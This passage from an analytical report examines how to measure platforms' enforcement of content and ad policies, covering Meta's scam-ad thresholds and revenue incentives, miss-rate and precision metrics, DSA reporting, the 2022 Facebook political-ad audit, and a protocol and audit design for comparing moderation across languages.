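| 0.95 | 98 | 402 | 2 | 440 | 404 |
| 0.80 | 188 | 312 | 12 | 540 | 324 |
| 0.50 | 328 | 172 | 72 | 1,540 | 244 |
| 0.20 | 408 | 92 | 192 | 3,740 | 284 |

With a threshold of 0.95, the platform misses 80 per cent of the fraudsters. More than half of those it misses (230 of 402) have a score of 0.7 or 0.9, so the software has identified them as probable fraudsters.

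Lowering the threshold has diminishing returns. Lowering it from 0.95 to 0.80 catches 90 more fraudsters but adds 10 wrongful bans, while lowering it from 0.50 to 0.20 catches 80 more but adds 120. Even the lowest threshold in the table misses 92 fraudsters. In a lawsuit brought by users who had lost money to fake ads, Meta argued that its terms do not promise the "impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026). No threshold short of banning everyone would catch every violation, but that does not help a platform choose between 0.95 and 0.80.

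### What the formula assumes

The formula works only if the scores are well calibrated, meaning that 95 per cent of the advertisers with a score of 0.95 are fraudulent. Software often produces overconfident scores. If only 70 per cent of those advertisers were fraudulent, the same threshold would imply that a wrongful ban is only 2.3 times as bad as a miss (0.7 ÷ 0.3). In that case, Meta might have chosen a high threshold to compensate for unreliable scores. The Reuters articles do not report how well calibrated the scores were.

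The formula also gives every mistake of the same kind the same cost, though one missed scammer may sell a few shoddy shirts and another may take people's life savings. Nor does it specify whose costs to count. A threshold that minimises the platform's own costs may be far too high once victims' losses are included.

Finally, the formula allows only two choices, a ban or no action. Suppose a wrongful ban costs 19, a miss costs 1, and a human review that always reaches the right answer costs 0.5. The platform then minimises its expected cost by leaving alone advertisers who are less than 50 per cent likely to be scammers, reviewing those between 50 and about 97 per cent, and banning the rest without review. So if review is cheap and accurate enough, the high cost of wrongful bans does not by itself justify leaving probable scammers alone.

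### Flagged ads that run while they wait for review

Reviewing a suspect ad prevents harm only if the platform doesn't run the ad before the review is done. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Meta gave special treatment to ads bought through its 11 main partner agencies in China. When automated systems flagged one of these ads, Meta left it up until a person had checked it, which could take days or never happen. Meta called this "mistake prevention". According to one document, the delay was long enough for scammers "to accomplish their objectives".

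Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz tested the system with ads that offered a return of 10 per cent a week, which broke Meta's rules against get-rich-quick schemes. He bought them through resellers with access to protected accounts and told the resellers that the ads would break the rules. The ads began running within 20 minutes and reached more than 20,000 users. In an earlier test without a protected account, Horwitz had confirmed that Meta often shuts down flagged ads immediately. The difference suggests that the type of account mattered, but the software may have failed to flag the ads that ran.

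### The commercial explanation

The formula so far counts no cost when a platform correctly bans a fraudster. But the platform loses whatever the fraudster would have spent on ads. If that revenue is R, the expected cost of a ban rises to (1 − p) × C_FA + p × R, and the threshold becomes

p > C_FA ÷ (C_FA + C_M − R)

Suppose a wrongful ban costs the platform 4 and a missed fraudster costs it 2. If banning a fraudster loses no revenue (R = 0), the threshold for a ban is 67 per cent certainty. The threshold rises to 80 per cent if R is 1 and to 100 per cent if R is 2. When R is 2, the platform has no financial reason to ban a fraudster, however certain it is.

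Critics accuse Meta of this kind of reasoning. The document that mentions $3.5 billion every six months also says this sum almost certainly exceeds "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads". California's Santa Clara County sued Meta in May 2026, alleging that the company had largely tolerated fraudulent advertisers and used the guardrails to block anti-scam measures that cost too much (Insurance Journal, *California County Suing Meta Over Scam Ads*, 2026). Meta denies that it deliberately accepts scam ads to protect its revenue.

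The best evidence for the commercial explanation comes from Meta's business in China. During the second half of 2024, a special team cut ads for scams and other banned content from 19 to 9 per cent of Meta's revenue from the country. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16 per cent. So Meta was able to stop many more of these ads than it usually did. Stone replied that the team had always been temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

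In May 2025, Meta's staff found 800 advertising accounts that had brought in $28 million in a month from violating ads. Most of the spending came from accounts with partner protections. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the partners, another answered that "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team instead proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million of the ads. Stone said the numbers were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

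Meta's main counterargument is that it loses money from scams in the long run. The Record's *Meta says it culled millions of scam ads* quotes David Agranovich, who leads Meta's work on disrupting threats, as saying that "Scams are bad for business" and arguing that they undermine trust in advertising. Rob Leathern, a former Meta executive, agrees about trust but found the rate of violations in China disappointing "because there are ways to make it lower", as Lazarus (2025) reported in *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic*. Lost trust is part of the harm from a missed violation, but it builds up slowly and is hard to measure, so a team with a revenue limit for the next six months will notice the lost ad sales first.

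Meta has also taken steps that could cost it money. Its staff estimated that verifying every advertiser's identity would cost about $2 billion, and that Meta could lose up to 4.8 per cent of its revenue because it would have to block some advertisers. It aims for verified advertisers to provide 90 per cent of its ad revenue by the end of 2026, up from 70 per cent. Meta (2026) expects the remaining 10 per cent to come from low-risk businesses such as local ice cream shops.

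All of this concerns fraud and banned goods. Meta would earn almost nothing from a dozen test ads calling for ethnic killing, and the documents do not give its threshold for hate speech. A company worried about rejecting paying customers might set high thresholds for every policy, including hate speech, but there is no direct evidence that Meta did.

### Ads linked to sites Meta already knew about

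A platform can also fail to use what people have already told it. In June 2025, Meta announced new technology to detect ads for "nudify" apps, which use AI to make fake nude images of real people. The news site Indicator later counted at least 11,336 ads for such services on Meta's platforms between February 2026 and its audit later that year. Meta eventually removed 85.7 per cent of them and took no action on 1,616.

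At least 5,909 of the ads, or 52 per cent, promoted domains or publishers that Indicator had already documented and shared with Meta. Meta could stop ads that link to a reported domain by checking them against a list of those domains, without a better classifier or a lower threshold. The 52 per cent may be too high if Indicator found some of the ads by searching for names it already knew, but that would not affect the count of 5,909.

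Meta replied that criminals were adapting their tactics to evade moderation, and that it would review the ads and act on them. Adaptation may explain many of the other ads, but it is a poor explanation for those that reused a reported domain.

The 332 ads with child sexual abuse imagery that Tech Transparency Project reported in September 2026 are harder to explain. After the group alerted Meta, the company took down the ads that were still visible. It also changed the records of more than 100 ads it had already removed, so that they cited child exploitation instead of its policies on adult content. Meta had been right to remove those ads but had recorded the wrong reason, so its count of child exploitation cases may have been too low. Dozens more such ads ran in the following days.

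Stone told Bloomberg, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that Meta does not tolerate any kind of child exploitation. Stone said that most of the ads had appeared fewer than 200 times and that the advertisers had spent less than $5,000 in total. The people behind such ads often change tactics, Stone added, and Meta keeps improving its detection.

Revenue from these particular ads is an unlikely motive because so little money was at stake. The harm from false alarms could not justify a high threshold here either. If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a wrongful rejection, the platform should, under the formula, act at a probability of 1 per cent. It more likely failed to detect the violations, though the protections for partner agencies, which placed several of the ads, may have contributed.

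### The case for a high threshold

Wrongful bans harm users. In March 2026 Meta banned a couple who taught English to nearly a million followers, citing its rules on fraud and deception. It rejected their appeal a week later and told them they could not appeal again, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (2026). Meta said its older tools made this decision and the four others that The New York Times had asked about. BBC News' *'There is a problem'* describes a Canadian business owner who lost income after a ban and regained the accounts a day after the BBC contacted Meta.

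BBC News' *Angry, confused and worried about police* reports that more than 500 people have complained to the BBC about bans, though Meta denied a wider problem on Facebook or Instagram. When the Oversight Board took its first case about a permanent ban, it received more than 750 eligible public comments. The Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) reports that they came largely from users who thought their own bans were wrong or did not understand them. Many said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation. These complaints can't establish an error rate, and some of the bans may have been justified, but a mistaken ban clearly harms the user.

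Missed violations can silence people too. In the case before the board, an Instagram user posted two threats of violence against a journalist. Meta reviewed them only after the journalist complained to employees she knew.

Meta's experience with posts gives some idea of the trade-off between mistaken enforcement and missed violations. In its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025*, Meta reported that it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States within months, partly by raising thresholds. Over the same period, violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07 per cent of what users saw to about 0.09 per cent. Meta attributed this partly to more sharing of such content and partly to its efforts to reduce mistakes. The increase is a tiny share of what users saw, but it means that they saw roughly 30 to 50 per cent more of this content. Meta had also switched off some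 faulty systems and added checks, so the higher thresholds were not the only cause.

Even after these changes, Meta removes posts on weaker evidence than it required for banning suspected scammers. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts its enforcement precision at around 91 per cent on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram, so about 8 or 9 per cent of its actions were mistakes. If Meta had acted only when it was at least 95 per cent certain, and its scores were accurate, at most 5 per cent would have been mistakes.

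A stricter standard for bans makes sense, because losing an account is usually worse than losing a post. The same standard is harder to defend for a single ad, because an advertiser whose ad Meta wrongly rejects still has an account and can edit the ad or ask for another review.

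## How should enforcement fidelity be measured?

To measure enforcement fidelity, people have to judge items against the written policy and compare their judgments with the platform's decisions. A good measure includes the miss rate and false-alarm rate in each language, and whether the platform's stated reasons are correct. Platforms' published figures usually cover only part of this.

### Why removal counts and overall accuracy mislead

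The number of posts a platform removes can rise because people post more violations, the platform moderates more, or its rules have changed, as *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023) points out. Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* gives the example of Meta, whose actions against adult nudity and sexual activity roughly doubled to 66.6 million in one quarter of late 2024. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled, so some of the extra removals were probably mistakes. Nobody outside Meta can work out how many, because not everyone who wrongly loses a post appeals.

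A fall in mistakes is ambiguous too, because a platform can make fewer wrongful removals by removing less. SMEX, a digital rights group in Beirut, argues that Meta halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States in early 2025 partly because it enforced less.

In 2021 Facebook reported that its systems had found over 97 per cent of the hate speech it removed, up from 23.6 per cent when it began publishing the figure. But Meta acknowledged in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) that this rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". A platform that removes 100 of 10,000 hateful posts, and finds 97 of those 100 itself, would report a rate of 97 per cent while missing 99 per cent of the hateful posts.

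Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is misleading because violations are rare. Suppose advertisers submit 10,000 ads, of which 100 break the written policy. Software that approves every ad is 99 per cent accurate but misses all 100 violations. The table compares it with two other invented systems. Precision is the share of rejected ads that break the policy.

| System | Violating ads rejected | Permitted ads rejected | Accuracy | Precision | Miss rate |
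|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 of 100 | 0 of 9,900 | 99.0% | None to calculate | 100% |
| Cautious | 10 of 100 | 1 of 9,900 | 99.1% | 91% | 90% |
| Thorough | 90 of 100 | 198 of 9,900 | 97.9% | 31% | 10% |

The thorough system catches nine times as many violations as the cautious one but has the lowest accuracy of the three. The cautious system has a precision of 91 per cent, which is also Meta's latest figure for Facebook. Meta could miss 90 per cent of violations and still have that precision, though the figure is not evidence that it does.

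### What each measure can show

| Measure | What it can establish | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Ad test | Whether the platform approves particular violating ads before they run | Later checks, and how common such ads are |
| Functional test suite, such as HateCheck | Which kinds of statement a classifier gets wrong | The threshold, account checks and human review around the classifier |
| Random sample of live content, reviewed again by experts | How much violating content is on the platform or in front of users | Violations the platform has already removed |
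| Appeal outcomes | That particular decisions were wrong | Every decision that nobody disputes |
| Platform's own precision figure | How often its removals are correct | Misses |

Appeals, even to a body such as Appeals Centre Europe, reveal little about ad review because there is rarely anyone to dispute a violating ad's approval. Functional test suites give the clearest diagnosis of a classifier's errors, but outsiders cannot run them directly on a platform's private classifier.

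### Measuring what users see

*Prevalence* is the share of views that go to content that breaks a policy. Dobi and colleagues calculate it for each policy and each day on Pinterest. YouTube's version, the Violative View Rate, comes from a random sample of views. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, reviewers judge the sampled videos, and YouTube calculates the share of views that went to violating videos, excluding spam.

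Prevalence counts views, so it gives more weight to a miss that a million people see than to one that nobody sees. For this reason Facebook called it its most important metric. But prevalence can be low even when the miss rate is very high. Engadget's *Meta's latest transparency report details bullying on Facebook and Instagram* reports that Facebook's own researchers estimated, in documents leaked by former employee Frances Haugen, that the company acted on only 3 to 5 per cent of hate speech. Facebook disputed this and pointed to its prevalence figures.

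A platform could have both a low prevalence of hateful posts and a high miss rate. Suppose people publish a million posts that all get the same number of views, and 1,000 of the posts are hateful. If the platform removes 40 of those before anyone sees them, prevalence is 0.096 per cent and the miss rate is 96 per cent. With no moderation, prevalence would still be only 0.1 per cent.

A platform can estimate its miss rate by reviewing a sample of the content it approved. With a simple random sample, reviewers have to read thousands of harmless items to find a few violations. *Operationalizing Content Moderation “Accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* recommends stratified sampling, in which the platform divides content into groups by classifier score and samples each group separately.

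For example, a platform correctly rejects 4,040 violating ads in a month and approves a million ads. Of the approved ads, 20,000 scored just below the threshold. Experts review 500 of those and find 100 violations, which suggests 4,000 in the whole group (100 ÷ 500 × 20,000). They also review 500 of the other 980,000 and find one violation, which suggests another 1,960. The platform has therefore missed about 5,960 of 10,000 violating ads, or 60 per cent.

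The estimated miss rate is weak because it depends heavily on a single violation in the low-scoring group. The estimate would be 50 per cent if the experts had found no violations there, and 66 per cent if they had found two. Reviewers should spend more time on this group than the few violations found there seem to justify, because it contains the ads that the classifier misjudged with high confidence, such as those in a language it cannot process.

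Measured prevalence also depends on who labels the sample. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), changes in reviewer training had already shifted several figures. In March 2026 Meta announced that it was starting to use AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect the change. In the next report, Meta put adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook at 0.07–0.08 per cent of views, down from 0.10–0.11, and attributed the fall to language models that had closed gaps in enforcement. If AI also labelled some of the new samples, the change of labeller may explain part of the fall. Meta could check this by having its old and new labellers judge the same sample.

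### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Very large platforms must break these down by official EU language. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) supplies a standard template. Very large platforms first had to use it in reports covering the second half of 2025, due by the end of February 2026.

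The template includes accuracy, precision and recall (100 per cent minus the miss rate), with separate rows for each moderation system, such as each classifier. It gives no formulas, so platforms choose how to calculate the indicators and explain the choice in a free-text column. The instructions specify recall "for automatically removed content", an odd phrase because recall depends on the violating content that the platform did not remove.

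Davy calls the accuracy information published under the Act so far "essentially meaningless". *Operationalizing Content Moderation "Accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* argues on legal grounds for reading "accuracy" as precision and recall together, because they remain informative when violations are rare and reflect the balance between users' rights. But its case study of Reddit found that the Act's wording would permit several ways of reporting recall. For example, a platform could count either missed posts or views of those posts, and get very different results.

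The language breakdown also has gaps. It covers Irish and Maltese but not Amharic, Burmese, Swahili or any other language without official status in the EU, and it leaves out violations that consist only of an image. The Act also created a public database of individual moderation decisions, but *Trading nuance for scale?* notes that platforms need not record the content's language there, so outsiders cannot use it to recalculate the figures.

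### How Meta, TikTok and YouTube define an error

| Platform | Published figure | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Precision of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, first half of 2026 | A removal that reviewers later judge to have been wrong |
| TikTok | 97.6% of automated decisions correct, second half of 2025 | An automated decision that later checks do not confirm |
| YouTube | Violative View Rate | A view of a video that breaks the rules |

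Meta and TikTok measure the share of their enforcement actions that were mistaken, while YouTube measures the share of views that go to violating content. These figures therefore cannot be used to rank the three companies, and none of them is a miss rate.

According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), reviewers label a sample of the content Meta has acted on. Two people may label the same item, with a third to settle disagreements. The sample covers several languages and most types of enforcement. Meta publishes the figures as global averages in a voluntary report, separate from its reports under the Act.

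Meta also uses precision to estimate the number of wrongful removals. It multiplies the error rate for each type of violation by the number of removals and adds up the results. When a category has too few samples, Meta uses the precision of the next broader category, according to its *False Positive Volume*. This is reasonable for a global total, but it can make a rare category with unusually poor enforcement appear average. Averages over time can also hide poor enforcement. In late 2025 a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false alarms at Meta, but the company still described its mistake rate for the quarter as otherwise consistent.

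TikTok's 97.6 per cent figure comes from its report for the second half of 2025, as described by Global Dating Insights. Its reliability depends on which decisions TikTok checked. A random sample would give a fair estimate, but if TikTok checked only the decisions that users appealed, the figure could be too high or too low. Even a small error rate would affect many uploads, because TikTok removed about 104 million in the first half of 2026, 94.1 per cent of them automatically, according to Social Media Today. If 2.4 per cent of the automated removals were still wrong, TikTok wrongly removed about 2.3 million uploads in six months.

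Outsiders cannot check these figures, or the breakdowns by language or country that Meta and TikTok publish under the Act, without the underlying samples. Zornetta (2026) argues that transparency reports mean little unless someone independent can verify them, and therefore considers the audits required by Article 37 one of the Act's main innovations. Davy says the audit reports have so far hardly dealt with how to measure whether moderation works, and sees more promise in Article 40, which lets approved researchers request platforms' internal data.

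### The 2022 audit of Facebook's political ads

Outsiders can also check live ads at scale if the platform makes them public. *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues, 2022) examined Facebook's rule that advertisers must declare ads about elections, politics or social issues and disclose who paid for them. Facebook looks for undeclared political ads and takes down those it finds.

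Facebook's Ad Library lists all the ads a page is currently running, but keeps an ad after it ends only if the advertiser or Facebook has marked it as political. To record unmarked political ads before they disappeared, the researchers collected ads about once a day from July 2020 to February 2021, from every page that had recently run a political ad. They checked each ad again 14 days after first seeing it to find out whether Facebook had acted. They gathered 33.8 million ads from 215,030 advertisers.

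Nobody could label that many ads by hand, so the researchers estimated each type of error differently. For false alarms, three of them labelled a random sample of 300 American ads that Facebook had detected as political. They agreed that 166 were not political and 65 were, and disagreed on the other 69. The false alarms listed in Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Samples of ads misclassified by Facebook* include a Las Vegas car dealer's ad for new models.

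To identify misses, the researchers relied on Facebook's rule that clearly political advertisers, such as candidates and parties, must declare all their ads. They counted any undeclared ad from these advertisers' pages that Facebook did not detect as a miss, so they did not have to interpret the ad's content.

| | Political | Not political |
|---|---|---|
| Detected by Facebook | 32,487 | 40,191 |
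| Not detected by Facebook | 116,963 | About 29.5 million, if the rest were harmless |

Cybersecurity for Democracy says that Facebook made the wrong decision for 83 per cent of the ads, but that figure leaves out the ads that Facebook rightly ignored. If we include them and assume that all the remaining undetected ads were harmless, Facebook was about 99.5 per cent accurate. The miss rate of 78 per cent and the precision of 45 per cent are more useful than either figure. The precision figure is generous, because it counts the ads on which the researchers disagreed as correct detections. They agreed with Facebook on only 22 per cent of the sample. The calculation also applies the American false-alarm estimate to the whole world.

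Facebook did much worse in some countries. Among clearly political pages, it missed 0.85 per cent of ads in the United States and up to 45 per cent in Malaysia. (These shares appear to include ads that the advertisers had declared, so they are not comparable with the 78 per cent.)

An ad test covers only the review before an ad runs, while the audit by Le Pochat and colleagues covered only ads that had passed that review. Facebook said it had rejected about 3.3 million submissions for the American market before the 2020 election, so the miss rate for the whole process must be lower than 78 per cent. The audit could also measure the harm done before later checks worked. Of the violating ads Facebook eventually caught, it detected half in under two days, but users had already seen the detected ads more than two billion times.

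The figures are now out of date, but the method is still useful. Applying it to hate speech would be harder, because no rule about the advertiser determines whether an ad is hateful. Experts would have to label large samples of live ads in each language.

### A protocol for comparing languages

Sabadin and colleagues propose a protocol for testing whether a moderation system serves speakers of different languages equally well. Native speakers write or check pairs of contrast cases in each language, because machine translation does not reproduce how people write. Some of the harmful cases contain no slurs or insults, and some mix languages or use an unusual script.

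For each language, the evaluators report the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, with the number of cases and an interval for each. Reporting only one of these rates can make the worst-served language look like the best-served. In the eleven-language experiment, the larger Qwen3Guard flagged a smaller share of harmless sentences in romanised Hindi than in any other language, because it recognised so little of the text in that language, whether harmful or harmless.

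As in that experiment, the evaluators also compare the system with individual native speakers. The system falls short if the 95 per cent interval for the difference lies entirely in the native speakers' favour. If native speakers find the cases hard, the system does not have to do better than they do. But this standard is too lenient if the native speakers labelled carelessly, so the protocol also requires evaluators to disclose who labelled the cases and how they resolved disagreements.

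The headline result is the gap between the best-served and worst-served languages, and chance alone can make this gap large. Suppose a system has a true miss rate of exactly 10 per cent in each of ten languages, and evaluators test 100 violating items in each. The results will scatter around 10 per cent, with a standard deviation of

√(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points

The highest and lowest of ten such results differ by about 3.1 standard deviations on average, so the expected gap is 9.2 points even though the system serves all ten languages equally. The next table gives the expected gap in other cases, from simulations by Sabadin and colleagues.

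| Languages compared | 50 cases each | 100 cases each | 400 cases each | 800 cases each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 12.9 | 9.2 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 15.5 | 11.1 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

Even if a classifier serves every language equally well, chance will produce a gap between the highest and lowest measured miss rates. The gap widens as more languages are tested and as the true miss rate rises towards 50 per cent. At that rate, with 100 cases per language, each measured rate has a standard deviation of 5 points, and ten languages would show a gap of about 15 points. Halving the gap takes four times as many cases per language.

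A test needs enough cases to distinguish a real gap from this background. If a system's error rate is 10 per cent in most languages and 20 per cent in one, evaluators need about 200 cases per language for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the worst language's error rate is 15 per cent, they need about 800. Harmful and harmless cases each require these numbers. Testing a single policy in all 24 official EU languages would therefore take about 9,600 cases to detect a 10-point difference and 38,400 to detect a 5-point difference. Most tests with violating ads have submitted 40 or fewer to each platform.

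A *permutation test* checks whether the gap in catch rates between languages is larger than chance would produce. If language makes no difference, it should not matter which language each result, "caught" or "missed", is assigned to. So the evaluators shuffle the results among the languages, keeping the number for each language the same, and calculate the gap between the highest and lowest catch rates. They repeat this thousands of times. The average of the shuffled gaps is the gap to expect if the classifier works equally well in every language, and the p-value is the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one.

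If several sentences come from one template, a system tends to get them all right or all wrong, so evaluators must keep them together when shuffling. Sabadin and colleagues did this for the larger Qwen3Guard. Its miss rates differed by 68.6 points between the best and worst languages, compared with 23.5 expected by chance, and fewer than one in 1,000 shuffles produced a gap that large. Its false-alarm rates differed by 11.2 points, compared with 11.6 expected by chance, so there is no evidence that it flagged harmless sentences more in some languages than in others.

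A more familiar method, the bootstrap, fails here. It repeatedly resamples the observed results and takes the range of the resulting gaps as an interval. The best-to-worst gap can never be negative, and resampling adds random variation that pushes it up. In simulations of ten equally served languages, the interval never included the true gap of zero. When the true gap was 10 points, the interval contained it 64 to 76 per cent of the time, instead of the intended 95 per cent.

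The protocol's main limitation is that it tests a classifier on its own. Measuring a platform's enforcement also requires testing the thresholds, account checks and people around the classifier.

### A design for an audit of ad review

An audit can combine this protocol with ad tests. The design below tests one rule, a ban on false voting information, in five languages, using 200 violating and 200 harmless ads in each.

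1. Before the test, several policy experts separately label every ad using only the published policy. The auditors drop any ad on which the experts disagree, and report how many they dropped.
2. Native speakers write each violating ad in all five languages, adapting the wording so that it sounds natural. Every ad has a harmless twin that gives the correct information in the same words.
3. The auditors use several accounts that are similar in age, country and spending history and have completed any identity check the platform requires. They assign ads to accounts and days at random, and submit each ad at least twice, from different accounts. If the platform suspends an account, they record this as one decision about the account, not as dozens about ads.
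4. They schedule the ads far ahead and record the decision and the stated reason after a day, after several days and just before withdrawing the ads. As YouTube's delayed rejections in 2022 showed, one early check can miss a later decision.
5. They compare the stated reason with the rule that the ad broke. A rejection for missing identification or bad grammar does not count as recognising the false information.
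6. They publish the counts, both error rates and their intervals for each language, and the share of ads that received different decisions on resubmission. To compare languages, they run a permutation test that shuffles results only among translations of the same ad, which prevents an unusually difficult ad from distorting the comparison. They keep repeated submissions of an ad together, since these are not independent evidence.

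Invented results for two of the languages show why the harmless twins and the reasons matter. The ranges are 95 per cent intervals, and each ad counts once.

| Result | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Violating ads approved | 40 of 200 (15–26%) | 40 of 200 (15–26%) |
| Violating ads rejected for the right reason | 150 of 200 (69–80%) | 40 of 200 (15–26%) |
| Harmless ads rejected | 10 of 200 (3–9%) | 90 of 200 (38–52%) |

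An ordinary ad test would show the same miss rate, 20 per cent, in both languages. But in Language B the platform also rejects nearly half of the truthful ads and seldom gives the right reason for rejecting false ones, so it is probably reacting to the subject of voting. The auditors could also count the pairs in which the platform rejects the violating ad and approves its twin. A platform that approved everything or rejected everything would score zero.

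A platform may cite only one of several broken rules, so someone with access to the system could also test it by changing the policy. The benchmark that accompanies *SingGuard* pairs each item with one policy that forbids it and one that does not. If a classifier rejects the item under both policies, it is not applying the rule it cites.

Submitting 400 ads twice in each of five languages takes 4,000 submissions. Campaign groups could hardly submit that many violating ads, but a regulator or an official auditor might arrange it. A smaller version with 50 violating and 50 harmless ads per language needs 500 ads, about as many as volunteers posted in the 2018 test, which used harmless ads. It could reveal only large differences between languages, since even at an error rate of 10 per cent, five equally served languages would show a gap of nearly 10 points between the best and worst by chance.

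### Ethics and tuning to the test

Ad tests expose some people to violent material even if the ads never run. The native speakers who write or check the ads have to read calls for murder, and moderators may have to as well. Auditors should use only as many violent ads as the comparison needs, and test rules about less disturbing content where these would answer the same question. They should also warn and support the people who prepare the ads. Auditors, rather than volunteers, should bear the legal risks and the risk of losing an account.

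An ad could also run by mistake, so a second person should confirm each withdrawal. Letting a violating ad run would reveal more about later checks, but it would put the public at risk. Le Pochat and colleagues avoided this by studying ads that were already running. They collected only public data, named no individual advertisers, and discussed their findings with Facebook. Their collection may have breached Facebook's ban on automated scraping, but they argued that the public interest justified it. Using dummy accounts to test ads raises the same conflict with platforms' terms.

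Once test results are published, a platform can block the ads they describe without getting better at enforcing the rule, as Facebook may have done in Brazil in 2022. Public test suites may also end up in training data. HateCheck has been available since 2021, and Sabadin and colleagues acknowledge that the models they tested may have been trained on it.

One protocol for measuring enforcement fidelity keeps test cases out of training data and replaces them regularly. Auditors could publish a randomly chosen half of the ads, so that others can check their quality, and keep the other half secret for the next round. If the platform then does much better on the published half, it has probably tuned its system to those ads. The platform cannot contest the labels of ads it has not seen, but an independent body that holds the full set could hear such complaints.

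Platforms may also recognise the auditors and treat their ads differently. A test system that the platform builds for regulators would spare moderators from reviewing test ads and remove the risk of one running, but the platform could make it stricter than its ordinary review. Auditors could submit a small random share of the same ads through ordinary accounts and compare the decisions. If the test system rejects many ads that the ordinary review approves, its results are a poor guide to how the platform treats real advertisers.
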